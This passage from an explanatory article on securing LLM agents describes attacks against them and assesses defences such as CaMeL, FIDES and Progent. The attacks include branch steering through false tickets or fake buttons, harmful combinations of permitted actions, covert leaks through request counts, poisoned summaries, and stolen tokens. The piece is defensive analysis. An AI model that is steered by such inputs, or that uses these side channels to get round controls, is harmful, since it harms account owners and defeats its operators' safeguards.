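An attacker can sometimes exploit an agent without adding a step to its plan. Suppose the fictional game's agent freezes an account if a ticket reports it stolen, and otherwise sends a standard reply. An attacker could file a false report about a rival's account. The reading model returns "yes", and the agent freezes the account as planned.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this "branch steering". It describes how a fake button can lead an agent that operates a computer through its screen down a dangerous path already in its plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) tests a defence that adds constraints to each branch. For the game, it would be better to use an ordinary check that lets the agent freeze an account only if its owner filed the ticket from a logged-in session or an employee has confirmed the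 theft.

Several permitted actions can also combine to cause harm, as *SoK* (2026) points out about CaMeL. For example, the rules might let the agent copy ticket details into a shared troubleshooting guide and send that guide to customers. Neither action looks dangerous alone, but together they could expose one player's details to another.

The pattern of an agent's actions can reveal information too. In Tallam and Miller's example, a program contacts a server once for every unit of a secret number. The server's owner can learn the number by counting the requests, even if none contains it. FIDES does not prevent this kind of leak either. Costa and colleagues chose to block only direct transfers of data because blocking every indirect clue would make most agents unusable.

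The text an agent writes is another weak point. Costa and colleagues note that a malicious email could make the reading model produce an empty summary. A malicious support ticket might similarly make the model's summary state that the player had proved ownership of an account. The planning model would remain safe, but an employee who trusted the summary might not notice that it was false. Shi and colleagues say that Progent is not meant to stop attacks that affect only text.

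### Customers who attack, wrong rules and stolen tokens

All three systems were designed for a trustworthy user whose agent reads untrustworthy text, but in a public support chat, the user may be the attacker. FIDES labels users' messages as trusted by default, so the address that an Instagram attacker typed into the chat would have counted as trusted. An operator could label all customers' messages untrusted, but the rule for consequential actions would then block honest customers' changes too. These systems therefore cannot replace an ownership check based on the customer's login.

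CaMeL, FIDES and Progent cannot correct a wrong rule, so they help only if someone has correctly decided who should receive what. If Meta had put CaMeL around its recovery tool but left out the comparison with the address on file, the interpreter would still have sent the reset link.

An attacker with a stolen token can bypass these rules. The thieves who took Drift's tokens sent their requests straight to Salesforce, so a checkpoint between Drift's chatbot and its tools would never have received them. Okta's data stayed safe because Salesforce, which stored the records, rejected requests from unapproved network addresses.
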